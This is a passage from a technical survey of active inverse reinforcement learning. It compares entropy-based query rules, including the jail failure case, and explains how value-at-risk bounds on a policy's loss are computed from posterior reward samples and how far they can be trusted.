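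Lopes and colleagues explain the difference by how much one answer reveals about other states. If the expert moves right in some cell of the 15×15 grid, the goal is probably not to the left, so the learner also learns something about every cell on the way. When each cell has an independent reward, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, so an answer in one cell constrains the other cells very little. The learner then has to ask about most of the states, and the order hardly matters. They expect an advantage again if the prior favours equal rewards in neighbouring cells, since this links the states together.

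The explanation is reasonable, but some of the failure may come from the sampling rather than the query rule. On both grids, the learner approximated the posterior by finding the single most probable reward with gradient ascent and sampling only near it, with 15 samples in the first grid and 40 in the second. Forty samples near one point represent a posterior in 100 dimensions poorly. Bajgar and colleagues later found clear differences between query rules on grids with independent rewards, which also suggests that the null result does not hold in general.

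### Disagreement about the best action

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the resemblance to bisection to develop a method with a guarantee. They start from a finite list of candidate rewards and represent each candidate only by which action is best in each state. The expert picks the best action with a fixed probability, and serious errors are as likely as minor ones. IRL then becomes a classification problem in which the states are the inputs and the best actions are the labels.

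Let $h(s,a)$ be $1$ if candidate $h$ makes action $a$ optimal in state $s$, and $-1$ if not. With posterior weights $p(h)$, the score of a state is

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_h p(h)\,h(s,a) = 2\max_a P(a \text{ is best in } s \mid D) - 1,$$

and the learner asks about the state where $W$ is lowest. In other words, it looks for the state where even the favourite for best action has little support. If two actions have half the weight each, $W$ is 0, and if all candidates agree on an action, $W$ is 1.

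The guarantee needs an extra condition on the list of candidates. Melo and Lopes call two groups of states 1-neighbours if at most one candidate assigns them different best actions, and require a chain of such neighbours between any two groups. The line of 21 states meets this condition if there is one candidate for each gap, because the best actions in adjacent states differ only if the peak lies between them. The learner uses the chain when it is fairly confident everywhere but favours different actions in two neighbouring groups. The only candidate that distinguishes these groups must then have enough weight to change the favoured action, so the learner tests it by asking about one of the two groups, chosen at random.

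Under these conditions, and with a single best action in every state, the probability that the leading candidate is still wrong after $t$ questions is at most $|\mathcal{H}|(1-\lambda)^t$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ it is therefore enough to ask

$$t \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

questions. The rate $\lambda$ depends on the noise and on a coherence parameter $c^*$, which is low when some question always splits the candidates well and reaches 1 in the worst case. For two actions, with a true error rate $e$ and an assumed error rate $\hat e$,

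$$\lambda = \varepsilon\,\min\left\{\frac{1-c^*}{2},\,\frac14\right\}, \qquad \varepsilon = (1-2\hat e)\left[\frac{1-e}{1-\hat e} - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right].$$

Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time, the learner assumes 25%, and $c^*$ is at most 0.5. Then $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. With 500 candidates, 93 questions are enough for 95% confidence, and with 500,000 candidates the number rises only to 162. The number of questions grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, as one hopes for in a search by halving.

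The bound is vacuous unless the learner overestimates the error rate. If the learner assumes exactly the right rate, the two fractions in $\varepsilon$ are both 1, so $\lambda$ is zero. This is a weakness of the proof more than of the method, since the learner did well in Melo and Lopes's experiments even though it used the exact error rate of 0.1.

Those experiments gave the learner 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one, and averaged over 200 trials. In a driving simulation with 16,875 states, about 10 questions were enough to pick out the right candidate. A maze with 900 states took about 20. The maze's reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, and Melo and Lopes suggest that many candidates therefore implied similar policies over large parts of it. The difficulty depends on how much the candidate policies overlap and little on the number of states. However, the experiments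 compared the method with two other query rules and not with random questions, so they do not show how many questions it saved by choosing them. In practice, the true reward may also not be among the candidates.

One of the rival rules, which Judah and colleagues proposed in 2011, queries the state where the candidates' votes for the best action have the highest entropy. The two rules performed almost equally well with few actions, but vote entropy fell behind as the number of actions grew. The rules can choose different states. For example, the posterior might be split evenly between two actions in state A, while in state B one action has a weight of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each. The vote entropy is 1 bit in A and 1.77 bits in B, so Judah's learner queries B. Melo and Lopes's learner queries A, where the most probable action has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% in B.

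The guarantee has limits that match the null result on the 10×10 grid. If the family of rewards is rich enough to make any policy optimal, then all $4^{100}$ policies (about $10^{60}$) on a grid of 100 cells with 4 actions are candidates. The chain of 1-neighbours then breaks, no answer generalises to other states, and Melo and Lopes see little hope that choosing the questions will help. Ties are another obstacle, because when several actions can be optimal in the same state, $c^*$ easily reaches 1 and the bound is empty. In that case they either settle for identifying one optimal action per state or ask "is this action optimal here?" instead of "what is the best action here?". The new question has only two answers and restores the stronger result.

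### Three entropies called policy entropy

The literature uses "policy entropy" and similar names for three different quantities, and much of the disagreement over these rules comes from confusing them. Let $A$ be the expert's answer at a fixed state $s$.

- The *entropy of the action probabilities* measures how uncertain the learner is about the numbers $\pi_R(a \mid s)$. Lopes and colleagues estimate it with bins.
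- The *entropy of the best action* measures how uncertain the learner is about which action is optimal. This is the vote entropy of Judah and colleagues, and the rule of Melo and Lopes is a close relative.
- The *entropy of the averaged prediction* comes from averaging the action probabilities over the posterior, which gives the learner's forecast $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_R(a \mid s) \mid D]$, and then taking the entropy of that forecast. Kweon and colleagues proposed a rule of this type in 2023.

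The entropy of the averaged prediction mixes two things that a learner should keep apart. By definition, the expected information gain about the reward is the entropy of the answer now, minus the entropy it would still have if the learner knew the reward:

$$I(A;R \mid s,D) = H(A \mid s,D) - H(A \mid s,R,D).$$

Once the reward is fixed, the answer follows the Boltzmann-rational policy for that reward, so the last term is the average entropy of those policies. Rearranging gives

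$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)}_{\text{averaged prediction}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[H(\pi_R(\cdot \mid s)) \mid D\right]}_{\text{the expert's own randomness}} + \underbrace{I(A;R \mid s,D)}_{\text{information still to be gained}}.$$

At the start of the six-cell grid, with $m$ equally likely to be $-1$ or $-3$, the expert moves down with probability 0.33 or 0.78. The average probability is 0.56, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. The two policies have entropies of 0.91 and 0.75 bits, which average 0.83. Only the difference, 0.16 bits, is uncertainty that an answer could reduce. The other 0.83 bits come from the expert choosing at random between two actions of similar value, and would remain even if the learner knew $m$ exactly.

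The table compares the three entropies, in bits, in four situations. In all four, $\beta = 1$ and the action probabilities are divided into ten bins. The second and third rows are the two states from the earlier example about information gain.

| What the learner knows about the state | Entropy of the action probabilities | Entropy of the best action | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Information still to be gained from one answer |
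|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the grid, with $m = -1$ or $m = -3$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| One of two actions is better by 0.5, but not which | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Action 1 is better, by either 0.5 or 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Five actions are all equally good | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |

Only the entropy of the best action separates the two states where an apprentice might choose wrongly from the two where it cannot. The entropy of the action probabilities is the same in the first three rows. The entropy of the averaged prediction is by far highest in the last row, where there is nothing to learn.

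The entropy of the action probabilities is also related to information gain. If the learner could repeat the same question indefinitely, it would eventually learn the expert's exact action probabilities in that state. When there are finitely many candidate probabilities, the total information from all the answers equals the entropy of the (unbinned) action probabilities. In the third row, this total is 1 bit, and the first answer provides 0.13 bits. A high score on the rule of Lopes and colleagues therefore means that there is much to learn in a state, but not that the learner will learn it quickly.

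Odom and Natarajan (2015), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how easily randomness in a policy is confused with uncertainty about the policy. They accept that uncertainty about the reward need not be uncertainty about the policy, but their score for a state combines the entropy of the actions the expert has demonstrated there with the entropy of the Boltzmann policy for the single reward learned so far. The second entropy measures the expert's randomness under that one reward. Because it doesn't include disagreement between rewards, it is the same whether the learner is certain of that reward or has only just started.

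Odom and Natarajan tested their method on a small grid with obstacles, where the expert could advise which actions to prefer. With ten pieces of advice, the learner reached the goal in 33.3% of games, compared with 9.9% when it asked about random states. With five pieces, it did worse than with random states, at 6.1% against 9.7%. They present these as initial results, which are too few to show which part of the score produced the improvement.

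The averaged prediction did better in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018), which tested it in random decision problems with 100 states and 10 actions. The learner, which models behaviour with a set of subgoals, queried an action in the state where the averaged prediction had the highest entropy. Over 200 runs it lost less value than a learner that selected states at random. So did two variants, one selecting the state where the most probable action had the lowest probability, and the other the state where the two most probable actions were closest in probability.

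The simulated expert is a likely reason for this success. It chose the optimal action with probability 0.9 in every state and otherwise picked one of the nine others at random, so its randomness was 0.79 bits everywhere. When the expert's randomness is the same in every state, it adds a constant to every score, so ranking states by the entropy of the averaged prediction is the same as ranking them by information gain. With a fixed error rate and a single best action, the action probabilities also depend only on which action is best, so their entropy equals the entropy of the best action. The three quantities then largely agree. This argument is not exact for Šošić and colleagues, whose learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert. The rankings can differ when the expert's randomness varies between states, as it always does for a Boltzmann-rational expert unless the gaps between the actions'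 values happen to be the same everywhere.

### The jail

The averaged prediction fails completely in the 6×6 grid mentioned earlier, which Bajgar and colleagues built with mud, water and lava. The goal has a reward of 100, ordinary cells have a reward of $-1$, and the unknown terrain rewards lie between $-100$ and 0. One corner is a jail. An agent in the jail receives a negative reward and can never leave, whatever it does.

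All five actions in the jail (four directions and staying put) have the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each with probability 0.2. The averaged prediction is uniform and its entropy is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions. The learner therefore asks about the jail. Every answer has probability 0.2 under every reward, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior does not change. The scores don't change either, so the learner keeps asking about the jail forever.

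Kweon and colleagues designed their rule for whole trajectories, where the learner adds up the entropies at the states it expects the expert to visit. This does not help, because an expert who starts in the jail stays there, so every step adds the maximum entropy. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiment, the learner using this rule asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. When the score was information gain about either the reward or the regret, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

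The same failure can occur without a jail. Terminal states also cause it if the learner can ask about them, since no action there has any effect. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that three equally good actions are enough. If the learner knows that three actions tie for best and the others are far worse, the entropy of the averaged prediction is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. In a state where one of two actions is best and the learner does not know which, the entropy is at most 1 bit, provided the other actions are far worse. The learner therefore prefers to ask about the first state, even though the answer cannot help it choose better actions.

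Subtracting the expert's own randomness fixes this and leaves the information gain. It requires almost no extra computation, because the learner already has the action probabilities for each sampled reward and only needs to average their entropies. In the jail, the result is $2.32 - 2.32 = 0$.

The rule of Lopes and colleagues also gives the jail a score of zero, since every sampled reward puts each action probability at 0.2. But this works only because the learner knows in advance that the actions are equivalent. If a state instead has two equally good actions, and the learner starts with a broad prior on the difference between their rewards, the posterior for the probability of action 1 narrows around 0.5 as answers come in. With an even number of bins, such as ten, 0.5 is a bin edge, so part of the posterior falls in the bin above and part in the bin below, however narrow the posterior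 is.

After a few hundred answers, the share above the edge is about equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average entropy for such a share is 0.72 bits, and more answers do not reduce it. The entropy of the best action has the same defect, because the learner never finds out which of two equal actions is better. By the thousandth answer (with $\beta = 1$), the apprentice's expected loss from choosing the wrong action is below 0.03, yet both scores are as high as they would be for a serious doubt. Unlike the jail, this does not stop all learning, because the learner still asks about states with higher scores. But it wastes questions, and an entropy threshold may never work as a signal to stop.

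### The two-state objection

Bajgar and colleagues use a two-state example to make a separate objection to the rule of Lopes and colleagues. In state $s_1$, the learner knows that action 2 gives a reward of 1 and that action 1 gives either 5 or 7, with equal probability, so action 1 is best in either case. In $s_0$, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner does not know which is better. An apprentice can gain from a question only in $s_0$. But with $\beta = 2$, Bajgar and colleagues calculate a score of 0.860 bits for $s_0$ and 1.0 for $s_1$, so the learner would ask about $s_1$.

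Both numbers are easy to check. In $s_0$ the difference between the rewards is $-1$, 0 or 1 with probability 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. The expert then chooses action 1 with probability 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88, and the entropy of three outcomes with those weights is 0.860 bits. In $s_1$ the difference is 4 or 6. The expert chooses action 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} = 0.99966 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-12}} = 0.99999,$$

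and two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit.

This calculation treats 0.99966 and 0.99999 as separate outcomes, which the rule of Lopes and colleagues does only when the bins are extremely narrow. With $K$ bins, the top bin runs from $1 - 1/K$ to 1, so it contains both probabilities as long as $1/K$ is greater than $1/(1+e^8)$, that is, for any $K$ up to 2,981. Bajgar and colleagues used ten bins in their experiments. With ten bins, $s_1$ scores 0 and $s_0$ still scores 0.860, because 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 fall into different bins, so the learner correctly asks about $s_0$. The example therefore counts against an idealised version of the rule with infinitely fine bins, but not against the rule that Lopes and colleagues published.

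Infinitely fine bins would be a bad idea in this example even if the goal were to learn the reward. The expert chooses action 2 in $s_1$ about once in 3,000 visits under one reward and once in 163,000 under the other, so the learner would need thousands of answers to tell the two rewards apart. The entropy of the action probabilities in $s_1$ is one bit, but one answer there gives only 0.00015 bits of information about the reward, compared with 0.085 bits for one answer in $s_0$.

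The objection applies again when the expert is less reliable. If $\beta$ is lowered from 2 to 0.5, with the same rewards and ten bins, the expert chooses action 1 in $s_1$ with probability 0.88 or 0.95. These values fall on either side of the bin edge at 0.9, so the score is 1 bit. In $s_0$ the probabilities are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, which fall in separate bins, and the score is 0.860. These are the scores that Bajgar and colleagues gave, and now the published rule does produce them. The learner therefore asks about $s_1$, where no answer can change what the apprentice does, although a question in $s_0$ would lower the apprentice's expected loss there from 0.09 to 0.07.

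| Setting | Score of $s_0$ (best action unknown) | Score of $s_1$ (best action known) | The learner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$, infinitely fine bins | 0.860 | 1.0 | $s_1$ |
| $\beta = 2$, ten bins | 0.860 | 0 | $s_0$ |
| $\beta = 0.5$, ten bins | 0.860 | 1.0 | $s_1$ |

The objection is sound in principle. The rule measures uncertainty about how often the expert takes each action, which can be high even when the best action is certain. How much this matters depends on the expert and the bins. When $\beta$ is high compared with the gaps between actions, the probabilities of clearly best actions all fall in the top bin, and the rule behaves much like the entropy of the best action. When $\beta$ is low, the probabilities spread over the middle bins, and the size of the gap also affects the entropy.

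A designer can also move the rule in either direction by choosing $K$. With two actions and $K = 2$, the only bin edge is at 0.5, and (ties aside) the score is exactly the entropy of the best action. Using the optimal policy for each sampled reward instead of the Boltzmann-rational one has a similar effect for any number of actions, and it gives $s_1$ a score of zero at every $\beta$. With more than two actions, though, coarse bins can miss a change in the best action. If one sampled reward implies probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 and another implies 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, ten bins put all of them between 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is zero.

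Using the entropy of the best action answers the objection of Bajgar and colleagues, but it doesn't measure how bad a mistake could be. If two actions are equally likely to be best in a state, the entropy is 1 bit whether choosing the wrong one reduces the return by 0.01 or by 100.

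## Bounding value loss from sampled rewards

Value loss measures how bad a mistake could be. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$ it is

$$L(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R,$$

where both values are averages over the starting states. The learner doesn't know the expert's true reward, so it can't compute the true loss. It can hold the policy fixed, compute the loss under each reward in its posterior, and so obtain a probability distribution over losses.

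In the six-cell grid, suppose the posterior for $m$ is uniform between $-5$ and $-1$ and the apprentice takes the detour. It loses $m + 1.71$ if $m$ is above $-1.71$, and nothing otherwise. The loss is zero with probability 0.82 and never exceeds 0.71. There is a 95% probability that $m$ is below $-1.2$ and the loss is at most 0.51. This bound is the value-at-risk (VaR) of the detour at $\alpha = 0.95$. The same calculation gives 3.09 for wading.

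### Fixing the scale

Potential shaping does not change the value loss. Neither does adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends, which is a special case of shaping. But doubling every reward doubles the loss, so a bound on the loss is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. In the grid, the known reward of 10 for the goal sets that scale.

When all the rewards are unknown, a convention has to fix their scale. Brown and Niekum, for example, require the absolute feature weights to sum to 1, or $\|w\|_1 = 1$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected feature counts, or how often it encounters each feature, with later encounters discounted. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, every count lies between 0 and 10. The counts of two policies then differ by at most 10 in any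 feature, and because the absolute weights sum to 1, no policy can lose more than 10 in value.

Under this convention, adding a constant to the weights can change the loss. Suppose every cell of an endless grid is either grass, with weight 0.5, or gravel, with weight $-0.5$. Adding 1 to both weights gives 1.5 and 0.5 and leaves every loss unchanged. But these weights sum to 2, so normalising them gives 0.75 and 0.25, which halves the gap between grass and gravel and therefore halves every loss. An almost perfect expert would behave nearly the same under both normalised rewards, so its demonstrations provide little evidence about which loss is right. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) removes both ambiguities by dividing the loss by that of a random policy.

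### Bounding the return instead

A learner can also bound a policy's return instead of its value loss. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compute a value that the policy's expected return exceeds with 95% posterior probability. This takes less computation because the learner doesn't have to find the optimal policy for each sampled reward. However, adding a constant to the reward function changes the return, and therefore the bound.

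In the earlier two-action example, a learner with unlimited data knows that action 1 is better by 1, so choosing action 1 has a loss of zero. But the return of action 1 is $r_1$, which still has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The 95% lower bound on the return therefore stays at $0.5 - 1.645 \times 0.71 = -0.66$, no matter how much data the learner has.

Brown and colleagues inferred rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing scored no points but survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies. Small errors in the reward per step can matter a lot in such a long episode. An error of 0.001 per step adds about 100 to the idle policy's return, but only about 3 to the return of the trained policy, which lasted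 2,965 steps. The lower bound correctly ranked the idle policy below the trained one, at $-1{,}557$ compared with 31.5.

In Breakout the lower bound was misleading. An idle policy received a bound of 1.0, while a policy that scored 401 points received $-370$, probably because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and nothing in the data resembled such good play. Once the learner had seen one ranked game from each policy, the bounds changed to $-13.5$ and 289. (A bound on the loss would not have removed the problem entirely. In a game that can end, a reward for every step is a real incentive to survive, so it changes the loss as well.)

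### Choosing which loss to report

Brown and Niekum bound the loss in four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the optimal value and subtract the value of $\pi$, which gives the loss $L(\pi, R_i)$.
3. Sort the losses in ascending order, $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots \le Y_N$.
4. Report $Y_k$, with $k$ large enough that $Y_k$ is at least the VaR with probability $1-\delta$.

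The 950th smallest of 1,000 sampled losses falls below the true 95% quantile about half the time, because the samples are random. The learner therefore needs a loss slightly higher in the ranking, and the binomial distribution determines how much higher.

Let $\nu$ be the true $\alpha$-quantile. Each sampled loss falls below $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$, so if the samples are independent, the number of losses below $\nu$ is binomial. The $k$th smallest loss is at least $\nu$ exactly when no more than $k-1$ losses fall below $\nu$. Therefore

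$$P(Y_k \ge \nu) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i},$$

and the learner takes the smallest $k$ for which this is at least $1-\delta$. The loss often has a lump of probability at zero, because the policy is optimal for many of the sampled rewards. The probability of falling below $\nu$ can then be less than $\alpha$, which only makes the bound safer.

Brown and Niekum approximate the binomial by a normal distribution and obtain

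$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil,$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.95$ this is $\lceil 950 + 11.34 - 0.5 \rceil = 961$. The exact binomial gives 962: the 961st loss is high enough with probability 94.0%, and the 962nd with probability 95.6%.

The discrepancy comes from the upper limit of the sum. Brown and Niekum sum to $k$, which includes the case where exactly $k$ losses fall below $\nu$, but in that case the $k$th loss is too low. Trinh and colleagues correctly stop their sum at $k-1$ but take $k$ directly from the inverse of the binomial distribution, which again gives 961. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes the method to Wilks in 1941 and states the version that gives 962.

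An error of one place hardly matters with 1,000 samples, but with few samples there may be no valid bound at all. Even the largest loss is too low if all $N$ losses fall below $\nu$, which happens with probability $\alpha^N$. For $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs $0.95^N \le 0.05$, which requires at least 59 independent samples ($0.95^{58} \approx 0.051$ and $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). For $\alpha = 0.99$ it needs 299. Both numbers appear in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), which applies the same rule to measurements of contamination. The normal approximation can give a bound even when there are too few samples. With 30 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$ it gives $k = 30$, although the largest of 30 losses has a confidence of only 79%.

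A learner with exactly 59 samples has a valid bound but usually a loose one. On average, the $k$th smallest of $N$ independent losses lies at the quantile $k/(N+1)$, which is 0.983 for the largest of 59 and 0.961 for the 962nd of 1,000. For the detour, whose true VaR is 0.51, the bound averages 0.64 with 59 samples and 0.55 with 1,000. The largest of 59 also varies a lot between repetitions. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 sets of 59 values, and the maxima of 234 sets exceeded the reference maximum of about 45.

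### Two different probabilities

A "95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR" contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The level $\alpha$ concerns the reward. Up to 5% of the posterior lies on rewards under which the policy loses more than $\nu$, and drawing more samples does not reduce this risk. The learner has to get more demonstrations or choose another policy. The level $1-\delta$ concerns sampling error. It is the chance that the reported loss is at least as high as $\nu$, and enough computing time can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 without further input from the expert.

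If the true reward is a draw from the posterior, its loss is one more draw from the same distribution as the sampled losses. With independent samples, the chance that this loss is no higher than the 962nd smallest of the 1,000 sampled losses is at least $962/1001$, or 96.1%, rather than the 90% obtained by multiplying the two percentages.

Neither probability limits the loss in the remaining cases. A policy with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Brown and Niekum note that other risk measures could replace VaR in their method. One is conditional VaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is 80 in this example.

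### Bounds that ignore the posterior

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with two others that do not use a posterior. The first assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert's feature counts are $\mu^*$, the loss is $w \cdot (\mu^* - \mu(\pi))$. When the absolute weights must sum to 1, the worst possible reward puts all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most, so

$$L(\pi, R) \le \max_j \left|\mu^*_j - \mu_j(\pi)\right|.$$

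This is the worst-case feature-count bound. In practice the learner estimates $\mu^*$ by averaging the feature counts in the demonstrations, so it needs complete trajectories, preferably many.

The six-cell grid has two features, entering the goal and entering the mud. Suppose the expert wades and the apprentice takes the detour. The expert's discounted counts are 0.9 for the goal and 1 for the mud, and the apprentice's are 0.729 and 0. The counts differ most for the mud, by 1, so the bound on the value loss is 1. The loss would equal this bound if the reward function had a weight of 1 on mud and 0 on the goal. With $m = -1$, the normalised weights are $10/11$ for the goal and $-1/11$ for the mud, and the loss is 0.065, about one fifteenth of the bound.

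The second bound comes from Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008), who gave an algorithm whose policy is nearly as good as the expert's if it has enough examples. Brown and Niekum rearranged the guarantee to bound the loss after $n$ demonstrations with $d$ features:

$$L \le \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}}.$$

What the demonstrations contain plays no part in this formula, only how many there are. Halving the bound takes four times as many.

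### Results in grids and in traffic

The main comparison used 200 random 9×9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, each grid had its own random terrain weights, and $\gamma$ was 0.9. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The simulated expert was optimal, so the learner assumed a high $\beta$ of 100 (Brown and Niekum write $c$ for $\beta$). The policy under evaluation came from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 apprenticeship algorithm, because Syed and Schapire's bound also applies to that algorithm and the two bounds could then be compared. Accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the bound was above the true loss.

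| 95% confidence bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 0.98 |
| VaR at $\alpha = 0.99$ | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 1.0 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.0 |

Because no policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, the older bound conveys no information at any of these sample sizes. On the scaling in the table it falls below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations, and it needs 23,146 to reach the 0.9372 that the VaR method achieves with one. (With eight features and $\delta = 0.05$, the printed formula gives 102 for one demonstration rather than 142.59, and about 11,800 demonstrations rather than 23,146. Brown and Niekum do not explain the difference, but the VaR bound is far tighter on either figure.)

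The two bounds give different guarantees, however. Syed and Schapire's holds with 95% probability over the random demonstrations, whatever the true reward is, and needs no prior. The VaR bound is tighter because it gives less weight to rewards that the prior and the demonstrations make improbable. It was expected to work well in this experiment because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior. Under that condition, a correctly calculated 0.95-VaR bound should hold in at least about 95% of trials, so the accuracy of 0.98 confirms the calculation more than it tests the assumptions.

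The bound also has to work for poor policies. Brown and Niekum replaced the optimal policy's action with a non-optimal one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, accuracy fell as the number of errors grew, except for the bound at $\alpha = 0.99$. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for policies that were wrong in more than three quarters of the cells. Trinh and colleagues later tested the bound on their normalised loss in 5×5 grids with four features. The bound was correct in almost all of them and came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

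A driving simulation tested whether the bounds could rank policies. The car traveled faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and could change lanes or leave the road. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. It then evaluated three policies. One avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one stayed on the road and tried to hit other cars. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

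| Policy | Collisions | VaR bound ($\alpha = 0.95$) | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly. The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last, because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and collisions are so rare that they barely affect the counts. The VaR bound is based on the posterior, which can account for the demonstrator swerving whenever a collision was near. The experiment had no true reward, so it shows that the order is sensible but doesn't show that 0.85 is a valid bound.

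Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. A single demonstration had shown that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. Starting from the policy for the most likely reward, they repeatedly changed the action in one state, choosing the change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR, until no single change reduced it further. The final policy avoided the red cells because they might be much worse than they appeared. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose questions.

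### Correlated samples

The binomial derivation assumes independent samples, but MCMC samples are correlated because each step starts from the last. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which left about 500 samples. This thinning reduces the correlation but doesn't guarantee independence.

Suppose 1,000 retained samples contain only as much information about the quantile as 200 independent samples. By a normal approximation, the 962nd loss is then high enough only about 77% of the time, and the learner would have to report roughly the 976th to restore 95% confidence.

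Longer runs and wider thinning solve this problem if the sampler explores the whole posterior. A learner can also estimate the effective number of independent samples in its chain and widen the bound accordingly. Trinh and colleagues rely on a proof that the sampler converges rapidly, but Ramachandran and Amir proved this only for small rewards. A high $\beta$ has the same effect on the likelihood as large rewards, so the proof gives little reason to expect rapid convergence at a setting like $\beta = 100$.

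### The assumed reliability of the expert

An incorrect $\beta$ does more damage because more sampling doesn't correct it. Brown and Niekum simulated an expert that took a random action 20% of the time and computed the bound for several values of $\beta$. Higher values gave tighter bounds. For values above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still improved on the feature-count bound. At $\beta = 50$, the bound was often below the true loss because the learner treated the expert's mistakes as evidence about the reward.

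To calculate the effect in the six-cell grid, suppose the true value is $m = -3$, the alternative is $m = -1$, and the weights are normalised as before. The expert should take the detour but wades once by mistake. This one move multiplies the odds in favour of $m = -1$ by 1.5 with $\beta = 5$, and by 138 with $\beta = 50$. A learner that became confident in $m = -1$ this way would also wade, and would report almost no loss.

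Further demonstrations would normally correct the error. If the expert takes the detour on nine other visits, the odds favour $m = -3$ at either value of $\beta$. But Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state-action pairs, because they had found the likelihood sensitive to very frequent pairs. In this example, that would leave one wade and one detour, and the odds in favour of the wrong reward would be 1.04 to 1 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.3 to 1 at $\beta = 50$. Removing duplicates may therefore have contributed to the failures at $\beta = 50$, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the higher $\beta$.

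Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it. If the expert makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the expert is perfect, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate at every $\beta$, so a low value reduces confidence but doesn't rule out the true reward. They recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

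That advice also suits the loss when the rewards aren't normalised, because a learner that underestimates $\beta$ then infers rewards that are too large, and its bounds err on the high side. When the weights are normalised, their scale can't compensate for the error, and the inferred weights may be distorted instead.

Ghosal and colleagues' other remedy is to measure $\beta$. They gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and fitted $\beta$ to the answers. In their simulations, a learner that estimated $\beta$ from 20 answers performed about as well as one that knew the true $\beta$. However, people may be more reliable on a practice task than on the real one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets $\beta$ vary from one answer to the next, depending on how reliable each answer is likely to be. The method is for learning from people's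 comparisons of language-model outputs, but the paper suggests that it could extend to demonstrations.

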